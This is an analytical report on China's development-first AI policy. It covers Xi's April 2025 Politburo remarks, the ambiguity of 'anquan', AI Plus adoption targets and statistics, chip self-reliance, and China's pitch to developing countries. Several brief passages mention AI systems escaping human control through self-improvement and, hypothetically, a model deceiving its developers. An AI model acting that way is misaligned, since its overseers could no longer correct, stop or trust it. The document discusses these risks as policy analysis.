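# China's development-first AI policy and its official warnings of catastrophic risk

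## The April 2025 Politburo session and how to read Chinese statements on AI

China's leaders treat artificial intelligence (AI) first as a source of economic growth, technological independence and influence among developing countries. Their development-first policy puts building and using AI ahead of restraining it, and treats safety as a condition of development rather than a reason to slow down. Since 2024 official Chinese texts have also included warnings that AI could escape human control, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that it could threaten human survival. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, touched on both development and risk when he spoke about AI to the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Party.

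### What Xi told the Politburo

The April 2025 meeting was a "collective study session", at which an outside expert lectures the Politburo on one policy topic and Xi then gives a speech. The leadership holds one roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk described months of preparation and as many as three dress rehearsals, and argued that the sessions usually settle and broadcast the leader's view instead of trying out new policy. The public gets only a readout, a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, which was eight paragraphs long for the April 2025 session.

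The first sets out the themes of self-reliance, practical applications and "healthy and orderly" development. The second introduces the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision. Xi's speech fills the rest. He began by calling AI a strategic technology and praising China's progress, then admitted to "deficiencies and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, in the wording of Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). (The CSET translation lacks that admission, so a reader who relies on it alone will find Xi more confident than he was.)

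In the fourth paragraph, on winning superiority in AI, Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and for a full set of AI hardware and software under China's own control. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, took this as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. The fifth paragraph lists China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. Xi wanted companies to lead in turning these into products. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes this as the leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led innovation, in a system that had relied on universities and state institutes. The sixth paragraph covers policy support, from tax and government procurement to AI lessons at every stage of schooling.

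Risk first appears in the seventh paragraph, where Xi said AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese uses a slightly different term for each. In the bilingual text of *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the opportunities are 前所未有 (never before existing) and the risks 前所未遇 (never before encountered). Xi said officials should move faster on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

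Those systems are meant to detect problems and respond to them while development continues. Xi did not mention a pause, a cap on AI capabilities, or any condition under which a developer should stop. He left open the content of the laws he asked for, so they could in principle include such limits.

In the last paragraph, Xi described AI as a potential "international public good" and promised help for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. He also called for early agreement on global rules and standards. Bishop thought this read like a clever response to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI computing power.

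### The vocabulary of risk

Xi did not say which risks he had in mind. Much of the later argument over Chinese policy concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes deaths or disruption on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. An AI-run attack that cut off a whole country's water and electricity would be one example. According to Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in the November *Qiushi* essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, criminals carried out smaller attacks of this type in 2026, using AI to break into water and power systems in several cities around the world.

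Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and humans can no longer correct or stop it. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who runs a major AI laboratory, and his co-authors described one way this could happen. A system with general abilities could repeatedly improve itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that takes it far beyond human abilities. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses the paper in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024).

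Catastrophic-risk framing means discussing AI mainly through its worst possible outcomes, so that restraint looks like the natural response. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, came close to this framing in Zhang (张, 2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an interview for the Shanghai news site The Paper. He cited a 20% estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, which he attributed to pioneers of the field, and pointed out that aviation and the drug industry accept only risks far below 1%. He also called for slowing the AI race, partly to allow time to share AI's benefits fairly. An official can accept that a catastrophic risk exists and still reject this framing. Xi's paragraph mentions risks alongside opportunities and puts the opportunities first.

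Xi's statement is also hard to translate because *anquan* (安全), the word for what he wanted to ensure, means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against harm in general, as in aviation, and "security" for protection against an attacker. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) draws this distinction. *Anquan* can refer to keeping a powerful system under control, protecting a model from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive text off a screen, so translators have to choose an English word. Xi used the same Chinese words in 2018 and 2025, but the translations have him asking for AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018 and wanting to ensure its "safety, reliability, and controllability" in 2025.

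The meaning of *anquan* in practice depends on who is using it. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms, released standards for AI services that list 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first, according to Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025). Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions that test a chatbot's political reliability, among other things, and update it every month. One set of sample questions treats Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity.

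Elsewhere the word clearly means something closer to catastrophic risk. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee, the few hundred senior Party members who meet to approve major policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the clause appears alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety, though it did not specify which ones.

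*Anquan* is also half of a standing Party formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Xi introduced the formula in 2014, but it spread slowly and received its own section in a five-year plan only in 2021, according to Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. A manual that the Party sent to its committees across the country in 2022 compares the two goals to the wheels of a cart. Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* explains that under the manual, officials must weigh security in every field of work and can no longer rely on growth figures alone to prove that they have done their job. They must also reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, because a foreign government that can cut off a vital input has a "stranglehold" over the economy.

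For AI, this last demand makes a domestic chip industry a security measure as well as an economic one, so the formula often leads officials to build more. Sheehan quotes an older Party saying that policy advisers like to invoke: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An official text in China Daily (2023) ranks political security first when types of security compete. The formula has no rule for when a danger from AI itself should outweigh the gains from building it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from the national standards committee TC260, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" in its first principle but gives priority to innovation in the next line. The arrangement looks likely to last. In *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, Pei (2025) reads the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan as a continuation of the same security-centered development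 strategy.

### Which texts carry weight

In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology sent its Party branches a monthly reading list, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), with twelve compulsory items, including Xi's remarks to the Politburo. An article by Gao Wen about the historic opportunity of AI, rather than its dangers, was optional. Chinese officials sort texts in much the same way, so a foreign reader who gives a professor's warning as much weight as a speech by Xi will badly misjudge policy. The following scale is approximate.

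| Level | Kind of text | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party Congress reports and plenum decisions | The July 2024 call for an AI safety oversight system |
| 2 | Xi's speeches, Politburo readouts and State Council documents | The April 2025 remarks; AI Plus, the August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy |
| 3 | Essays in *Qiushi* and commentaries in the *People's Daily* | The November 2026 essay on threats to human survival |
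| 4 | Ministry guidelines and technical standards | The science ministry's 2021 ethical norms; the standards committee's safety framework |
| 5 | State tabloids such as the *Global Times*, and individual scholars | Gao Wen's 2021 paper |

CSIS calls the Party Congress report, which the general secretary delivers every five years, arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Directives from the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, hold a "supreme position in the hierarchy of orders", in the words of *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, because they carry the collective authority of the central leadership. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 also ranks near the top. The first of its four points, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), was about openness and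 innovation.

*Qiushi* is harder to classify. The Party leadership publishes it, but its essays are not binding orders. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called the November 2026 warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

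A speech by Xi has more political authority than a CAC regulation but less legal force, so a company can ignore the speech for a while but not the regulation. High-level texts show which issues the leadership wants officials to care about, while lower-level rules and standards set out what has to be done about them.

Exact wording matters at every level because the Party uses fixed phrases, known as *tifa*. Researchers at RAND explain that Party media repeat these phrases word for word, and that leaders believe rephrasing one changes the political judgment behind it. Changes of priority therefore tend to show up as small changes of wording. Unchanged wording is also informative. Qing Yuan's November 2026 essay repeated Xi's list of remedies from April 2025 almost exactly (laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response), even though the description of the danger had become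 much starker in the meantime.

### Who promotes AI and who polices it

Different agencies promote and police AI in China, and their relative influence has shifted with the leadership's mood. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces these shifts since 2017, when the government announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. At first the Ministry of Science and Technology ran the effort, with heavy investment and little regulation, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had a minor role. The CAC took over from 2020, when Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy could absorb a crackdown on technology companies. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which it saw as threats to the Party's control of information.

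ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. With economic growth weak and Chinese models behind, the leadership gave a larger role to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which now leads on AI Plus. The CAC kept its powers but used them more gently. Its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, which no developer could do. After public objections from scholars and private lobbying by the search company Baidu, the CAC issued a softer final version in July.

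Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. This pattern became less clear in early 2025, when a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence but the economy was still weak, giving officials reasons both to tighten control and not to. Companies must still file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it in China. The agency's experience is in policing content, and the leadership did not build it to handle catastrophic risk.

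### What changed after 2018

The Politburo had held one earlier study session on AI, in October 2018, with Gao Wen as the lecturer. Xi described AI as a strategic technology, stressed the need to master core technologies, and pointed to China's advantages in data and markets. These points would also have fitted the 2025 session. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, risk takes up a few sentences at the end of a long paragraph on using AI to improve people's lives. Xi asked officials to analyze and prevent "potential risks" and to study legal and ethical questions. He did not mention helping developing countries.

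By 2025, risk and the Global South each had their own paragraph. The risks were no longer described as "potential", and the remedies now included monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The session's topic had also changed, from the state of AI and its trends in 2018 to strengthening AI's "development and supervision" in 2025.

Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In the *Forum* on the session from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, Helen Toner of CSET found remarkably little new. She noted that Xi had not mentioned large language models or the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and that his lecturer came from an older branch of the field. Scott Singer of Carnegie considered Xi's remarks his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns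 so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, took a middle view. They thought Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction. A full paragraph on safety was unusual for a text at this level, they said, and they believed the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". But Xi had described no specific danger, and standards bodies already had detailed workplans that a speech might not speed up.

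Other contributors hardly discussed risk. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society interpreted the session as a response to American chip controls. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that China's leaders expect to compete with the United States by getting AI into wide use rather than by racing to AGI.

Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the text best. Singer based part of his case on the phrase "public good". He traced it to a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice and took it as a sign that Beijing was absorbing international ideas about safety. The ChinaTalk writer also thought the influence plausible but noticed that the phrase's meaning had changed. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good because preventing a disaster protects everyone, whereas Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a paragraph about supplying it to developing countries.

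## The case for development first: AI Plus, growth and self-reliance

Beijing's domestic case for putting development first starts from economic problems that have little to do with AI. In March 2026 the national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides government policy until 2030. Its opening chapter, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, openly acknowledges weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, a changing population structure, and risks from real estate and local government debt. The planners still want to double GDP per person between 2020 and 2035, and they are counting on AI to help.

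### Growth, ageing and the fear of falling behind

A country with fewer workers needs each of them to produce more, and China's growth already depends on such gains. According to the plan's table of indicators, GDP grew 5% in 2025 while output per worker grew 6.1%. If officials calculated both figures on the same basis, the number of workers fell by about 1%. The planners want productivity to keep rising faster than GDP until 2030. AI could help by doing jobs that employers struggle to fill, or by letting one person do the work of several.

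China also has an enormous industrial base to upgrade. In Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), Li Shupin, a researcher at a state institute for the information industry, described this as an advantage over richer rivals. Li argued that a complete industrial system gives developers the largest testing ground, and that a huge market lets them learn quickly what works. Li thought the United States was stronger in original research but too dependent on a few large companies, and that the European Union was slowed by the cost of its rules. Another researcher, An Yun, cautioned in the same article that having many places to use AI does not by itself make a country better at inventing it.

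The security argument starts with China's reliance on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, whose sale to China Washington has restricted since 2022. As AI spreads through factories, hospitals and power grids, the foreign "stranglehold" that Party officials fear would extend to all of them. A country that falls behind also has less money for defense and less ability to resist pressure. On this view, slowing down is dangerous because rivals may not slow down too. The planners make the point in general terms, writing that China must "consolidate security in the course of development" and gain the initiative in "fierce international competition".

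The argument is more concrete in cybersecurity. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said in Economic Daily that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) can now find software flaws cheaply and in bulk. Zhou argued that an organization without equally capable agents will be open to attack everywhere. Zhou's company sells this kind of defense, so some exaggeration is likely. The basic point is still sound, because attackers can keep using a tool that defenders give up.

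Chinese legal scholars have defended a milder position. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a set of essays on whether China needs an AI law, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described AI safety and development as "dialectically" one, meaning that each depends on the other. This is compatible with the view that unsafe AI would also damage development.

### What AI Plus covers

In August 2025, the State Council turned this case into a program by sending instructions on AI Plus to every province and ministry. The instructions, titled *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* and translated by CSET, cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

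The State Council wants researchers to use AI to make discoveries faster and turn them into products sooner. It wants industry to use AI at every stage from design to operation, and farms to use it in crop breeding, drones and smart machinery. The section on consumption covers new products, including connected cars, AI phones, household robots and companionship apps.

The livelihoods section covers work, schools, health care and the care of children and the elderly. Officials are to use AI to process paperwork, run cities, prevent disasters, police public order and manage online content. The section on global cooperation includes a promise to help developing countries build up their own AI.

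The State Council then lists eight kinds of support: better models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open-source software, skilled people, favorable laws and finance, and security. It wants a system for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", so that organizations can try AI without being punished for every failure. Under security, it names the technical problems of models whose workings nobody can inspect, "hallucinations" (false output stated as fact) and biased algorithms. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same remedies Xi had given the Politburo four months earlier.

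Under the timetable, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI should also be a major source of growth by 2030, and by 2035 China should have fully entered what the State Council calls an intelligent economy and society.

### How officials carry it out

The NDRC coordinates the program. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, explained the method at a press conference, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026). Officials and companies begin with single tasks that are dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, such as mining, working at height and disaster rescue. They try to produce examples that others can copy. For problems shared across an industry, the government sets up pilot bases, where companies can get computing power, models and data and work out common standards. Ministries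 then write more detailed plans for their own sectors.

By July 2026 the NDRC had set up more than 30 pilot bases and pushed state-owned companies to open over 1,000 of their operations to AI developers, Zhu and Zhang (朱 and 张, 2026) reported for state television in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*. One base, in the eastern city of Jinan, works on industrial software. Its operator plans 20 demonstration projects that other firms can follow, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

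The sector plans add their own targets. Under the manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The energy plan, the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), calls for research platforms and for training centers for people who understand both AI and energy. Local governments also write plans, such as the five-year AI plan of Chongqing, a large municipality in the southwest, which favors robots and agents for particular industries.

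Much of the pressure on companies is financial. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun of Yale wrote that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power. Sun concluded that the state makes following national priorities the cheapest option rather than ordering firms to build particular models or buy particular chips, and that firms act before they are required to.

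In late 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from more labor and investment. The opinions feature AI Plus prominently, so the program now carries the Party leadership's authority as well as the State Council's.

### What the adoption figures count

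Xinhua, citing the NDRC, reported in December 2026 that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80%. This does not show that China met its 70% target for 2027 a year early, because the two percentages describe different things and officials have not fully defined either.

The 70% target is for devices and agents. The State Council's examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. *The State Council issues the "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation"* (2025), a notice about the same document on the Chinese government's website, also includes "other applications" in the category. The State Council did not explain what the percentage is a share of. It could be people who own such a device, devices sold in a year, or firms that use an agent, and these would give very different results. If 70% of the phones sold this year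 had AI features, the share of all phones in use with those features would be much lower, because most people keep a phone for several years.

The 80% figure is about industries. Wang had already given it in July 2026, so the December report was not a fresh measurement. Neither account lists the key industries or explains how much AI an industry needs before it counts. Other official figures are far lower:

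| Figure | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Target for 2027 | New smart devices and agents | State Council |
| Over 90% | Target for 2030 | New smart devices and agents | State Council |
| Over 80% | July and December 2026 | AI in "key industries" overall | Xinhua |
| 34.2% | First half of 2026 | AI in key tasks at larger manufacturers | Economic Daily |
| Over 30% | End of September 2026 | Larger manufacturers that use AI | Economic Daily |
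| 10.6% | End of September 2026 | Firms that use large AI models to change their business | Economic Daily |

"Larger" here means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, a low bar for a factory. The figures can all be correct. If 30 of an industry's 100 firms use AI, one official could record that AI has reached the industry, and another could record an adoption rate of 30%. Counts of smart factories have a similar problem. After the same NDRC press conference, China Central Television's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026) gave a total of more than 56,000, while 人民網's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026), on the People's Daily's Japanese site, mentioned over 10,000 at an "advanced" level.

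None of these figures measures productivity. A factory counts as an adopter whether its AI system halves waste or goes unused. To find out whether AI makes firms more productive, researchers would have to compare output per worker, or per yuan invested, between firms that adopted AI and similar firms that did not.

State media offer individual cases instead. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) describes an asphalt factory in Shandong where an AI model adjusts the production settings. Control-room operators now intervene over 80% less often, and the workload on the factory floor has fallen by more than a third. These are large labor savings, but the article gives no figures for output or the system's cost, and the journalists chose the factory as a success story.

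The AI industry itself is still small relative to China's economy. In July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, called AI a powerful source of growth and said that related industries were growing by more than 30%, according to 中工网's *国家发改委：人工智能相关行业保持30%以上高增长* (2026). Economic Daily put the core AI industry at 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, equal to less than 1% of China's GDP of over 140 trillion yuan. Growth of 30% would therefore add about a quarter of a percentage point to GDP at most. The contribution is probably smaller, because the size of an industry usually means its sales, while GDP includes only the value that firms add to what they buy. The growth case therefore depends mostly on what AI does for the rest of the economy, where the official figures are weakest.

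### What the Five-Year Plan adds

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one from 2021. Three chapters deal mainly with AI and data. The first covers computing power, algorithms and data. The second repeats the six areas of AI Plus, with more detail on uses such as regulating power systems and forecasting renewable energy output. The third covers regulation, including security assessments and risk management over an AI system's whole life.

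The 70% and 90% targets do not appear in these chapters or among the plan's 20 headline indicators, none of which measures the use of AI. The closest indicator is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is meant to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. Officials class this goal as "anticipatory", whereas those for grain, energy and carbon emissions are binding. Missing its AI goals therefore has less serious formal consequences for a province than missing its grain target, though its leaders may still want to impress Beijing.

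Specialists differed on the plan's tone. Chorzempa noticed military metaphors and repeated calls to "accelerate", and compared the plan to the Trump administration's AI strategy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 leading language models.

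China's planners write eagerly about chips and practical uses of AI but much more cautiously about AGI, asking only for exploration of "pathways towards general AI". The writer Johanna Costigan pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI and does not imply a humanlike mind. She also noted that the government's 2026 annual work report did not mention AGI. In her reading, officials accept AGI as a long-term research goal but do not want the whole economy to depend on it.

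The planners are still pursuing more powerful AI. They want new model designs, feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and research on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output. The industry ministry also plans to work on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

The plan also follows up on Xi's call for company-led innovation. According to Ben Murphy of CSET, state-run institutions produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and their researchers have less reason to care whether anyone can sell the result. The planners therefore want companies to have more say over research. AI Plus addresses the same problem by increasing demand for developers' products.

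### Self-reliance in chips, computing power and software

Self-reliance means making chips, software and models without depending on foreign suppliers. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the DigiChina forum that officials wrote the previous plan before the main American chip controls and the boom in generative AI. He argued that the new plan aims to build a whole Chinese system of chips, software, data and applications that can survive foreign pressure, not just to catch up in a single chipmaking process.

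The planners call for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs across the chip supply chain, including better processors and memory, more advanced manufacturing, and Chinese versions of the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubts that the state can do much more to speed this up, because the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. Companies are making some progress. According to Sun, Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, and the AI developer Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final. Sun left open whether state-subsidized chips are technically good enough, and what happens if they are not.

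Schaefer thinks the state can help most with computing power. Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reported that China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power by August 2026. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The total is of little use for judging China's self-reliance, because Xinhua did not separate Chinese chips from foreign ones. It also doesn't account for how precise the calculations are or how much of the equipment is idle.

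Idle and scattered equipment is a serious problem. Schaefer put the rate of cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The gap grew because many state bodies built their own small data centers, which compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would. The government's answer is a national network that sends work to data centers with spare capacity. This would get more computing from the chips China already has, whatever happens to American controls.

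Software gets less attention abroad but matters just as much. Developers need operating systems, compilers and other tools to run a model well on a Chinese chip, and many existing tools were built around American hardware. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also serve self-reliance because a company with a copy can keep using it without a foreign supplier's permission. Xinhua counted over ten billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, including repeat downloads. The downloads are a sign of popularity and influence abroad, but the models may still run on foreign chips.

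### The economic objections and the official reply

Local officials have a record of meeting targets in ways that waste money. Schaefer described how local governments raced to build data centers to meet regional and national goals, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the computing power. AI Plus invites the same behavior. A target for devices is especially easy to meet. Wang expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, so the number of AI devices will rise as people replace old phones, whether or not they use the new features.

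The central government knows about this problem. In the new plan, it tries to take back control over where data centers go and promises early warnings when an industry builds too much capacity. Zhu Keli, a Chinese economist whom Xinhua often quotes on AI Plus, warned against following the crowd and putting concepts ahead of results, and he wanted projects whose returns officials can measure. Zhu's advice is sensible, but the published targets still reward adoption, so a mayor who follows the advice could look slower than one who does not.

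Jobs are the harder problem. *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (Yao and Qiu, 2025), by Xu Yao and Li Qiu of Fudan University, names imbalances in employment as one of three major challenges of putting AI to use. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* goes further, warning that each percentage point of growth from AI "could bring corresponding increases in social disruption". The Five-Year Plan itself describes a Chinese economy that already has strong supply and weak demand. If AI lets factories make more while workers lose wages, people will have even less money to buy what the factories make.

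In reply, the State Council promises training, assessments of the risk to employment, and support for fields that create many jobs. It also hopes that new AI products and services will lead people to spend more. Wang said that officials would first use AI for work that is dangerous or exhausting, and People's Daily Online insisted that industrial AI "is not about replacing people with machines". China's ageing population makes these assurances more convincing than they would be elsewhere, since many employers will struggle to replace workers who retire.

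But the NDRC's examples include office work as well as dangerous work. At the November press conference, it praised agents that review contracts, file customs declarations and assess insurance claims. A shortage of miners does not help a claims assessor who loses their job. The government wants to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, which gives it a reason to slow adoption in some offices if layoffs grow. So far it has not explained when it would do so.

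### Diffusion risk and frontier risk

The safety case for Beijing's approach depends on distinguishing two kinds of risk, because a country can have a lot of one and little of the other. Diffusion risk comes from using existing AI in more places, while frontier risk comes from building more capable models, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before.

Using AI more widely need not increase the risk from the most advanced systems. A model that reads X-rays does not get better at deceiving its developers when another thousand clinics adopt it. Wide use may even slow work on more powerful systems, because China is short of advanced chips and those running existing models cannot train new ones at the same time. In this respect, a government that wants modest AI everywhere is less worrying than one that wants superhuman AI as soon as possible.

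But wider use increases the number of failures. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every million actions. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day will make one about every three years, while a million of these agents will make about a thousand every day. Some mistakes, such as a wrong customs form, will be easy to correct, but others could injure people in a mine or cut off power to a hospital.

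Failures can also happen together. Human inspectors usually make different mistakes at different times, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and one bad update or cyberattack can affect all of them. More than 8,000 local clinics in China now use cloud services that analyze medical images with AI. If many of them rely on the same model, an error could affect patients across the country before doctors notice a pattern. In the Shandong factory, the AI can respond to a fault on its own, and operators who rarely intervene may be out of practice when it gets something wrong. A failure that spread through a national grid would be a catastrophic risk even if the AI was simple and had no aims of its own.

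Officials plan to be careful in some areas, but their priorities are mainly economic. Zhu Keli expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because the benefits there are clear, and wants schools, hospitals and government to go more slowly. In some of the early industries mistakes can kill people, but mining is already dangerous, and a machine that replaces a miner underground may save lives even if it sometimes fails. Judging which effect is larger would require accident records, which officials have not published alongside the adoption figures.

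China's style of regulation is better suited to some of these dangers than others. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained in the DigiChina forum that the new plan endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries. Under this approach, regulators let a technology spread and step in quickly when a concrete problem appears. This can work when early failures are small and visible, as when a delivery robot blocks a pavement, but it is a poor defense against a frontier model whose first serious failure might be too large to undo.

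Diffusion can also advance the frontier. Zhu Keli and other supporters of AI Plus argue that wide use will produce feedback that improves the models, and the State Council wants demand for new applications to drive scientific breakthroughs. Companies can spend revenue from customers on research. If the program succeeds, China will have more capable models as well as more widely used ones, and frontier risk will grow later.

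The argument that backwardness is a security risk has a similar gap. It is strongest for threats from other countries, such as a chip embargo or an attack with better cyberweapons, and much weaker for accidents. A Chinese-made chip protects a hospital from American export controls, but a faulty model will do the same harm on that chip as on a foreign one. The argument also has no stopping point, because a country can always fear falling behind. Meicen Sun, a scholar quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had talked about catching up with the United States. Many researchers found the new plan much more confident, but the planners still want to go faster.

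## The case made abroad: AI as a right of developing countries

Chinese officials also apply the argument about falling behind to other countries. They tell governments in the Global South that the great danger of AI is exclusion, because a country without computing power, data or trained people will have to buy systems from other countries and follow those countries' rules. They argue that international governance should therefore begin with access, training and computing power. Their offer also includes safety, but they seldom put it first.

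### The argument from the AI divide

According to World Bank figures cited in Qing Yuan's November 2026 *Qiushi* essay, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Many developing countries have weak digital networks and are severely short of the computing power and local-language data needed to build their own models. The gap reinforces itself because countries that build no AI have little influence over technical standards and must adapt to those that others set. Qing Yuan warned of a "new historical injustice", a phrase Xi had used in July.

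The Caixin commentary on the Five-Year Plan credited Chinese developers with seven of the 28 leading language models. If that is right, rich countries cannot have 87% of the leading models, so the World Bank was probably counting a wider or older set. Comparing rich countries with developing ones also obscures China's own position. China counts itself as a developing country, but it has most of what the others lack, and Laos may see itself as about as far behind China as behind the United States.

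The UN Secretary-General also raised this divide in a July 2025 report, warning that countries without the means to design, build and use AI could end up only consuming other people's technology or supplying resources for it. The General Assembly had asked for the report, which examines ways to pay for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries.

Beijing adds the language of rights. According to Qing Yuan, Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries care more about the right to develop on fair terms. If access to AI is a right, a restriction that keeps a country from using it is unjust as well as inconvenient, and whoever proposes the restriction has to justify it.

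### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 plan

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, asserts that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. In the text that China (2025) resubmitted to a UN commission on science and development, the opening lines mention risks that are hard to predict and call for equal weight on development and security.

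In 2024 China made the case for access to AI at the UN General Assembly, which adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI "capacity-building", meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. The resolution passed by consensus, with no government formally opposed, but it is a recommendation and doesn't oblige anyone to pay for anything. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organization, describes several training workshops that China has since held to carry out the resolution, as well as joint degree programs and shared open-source technology. The organization presents this help as a way for countries to move from importing technology to inventing it.

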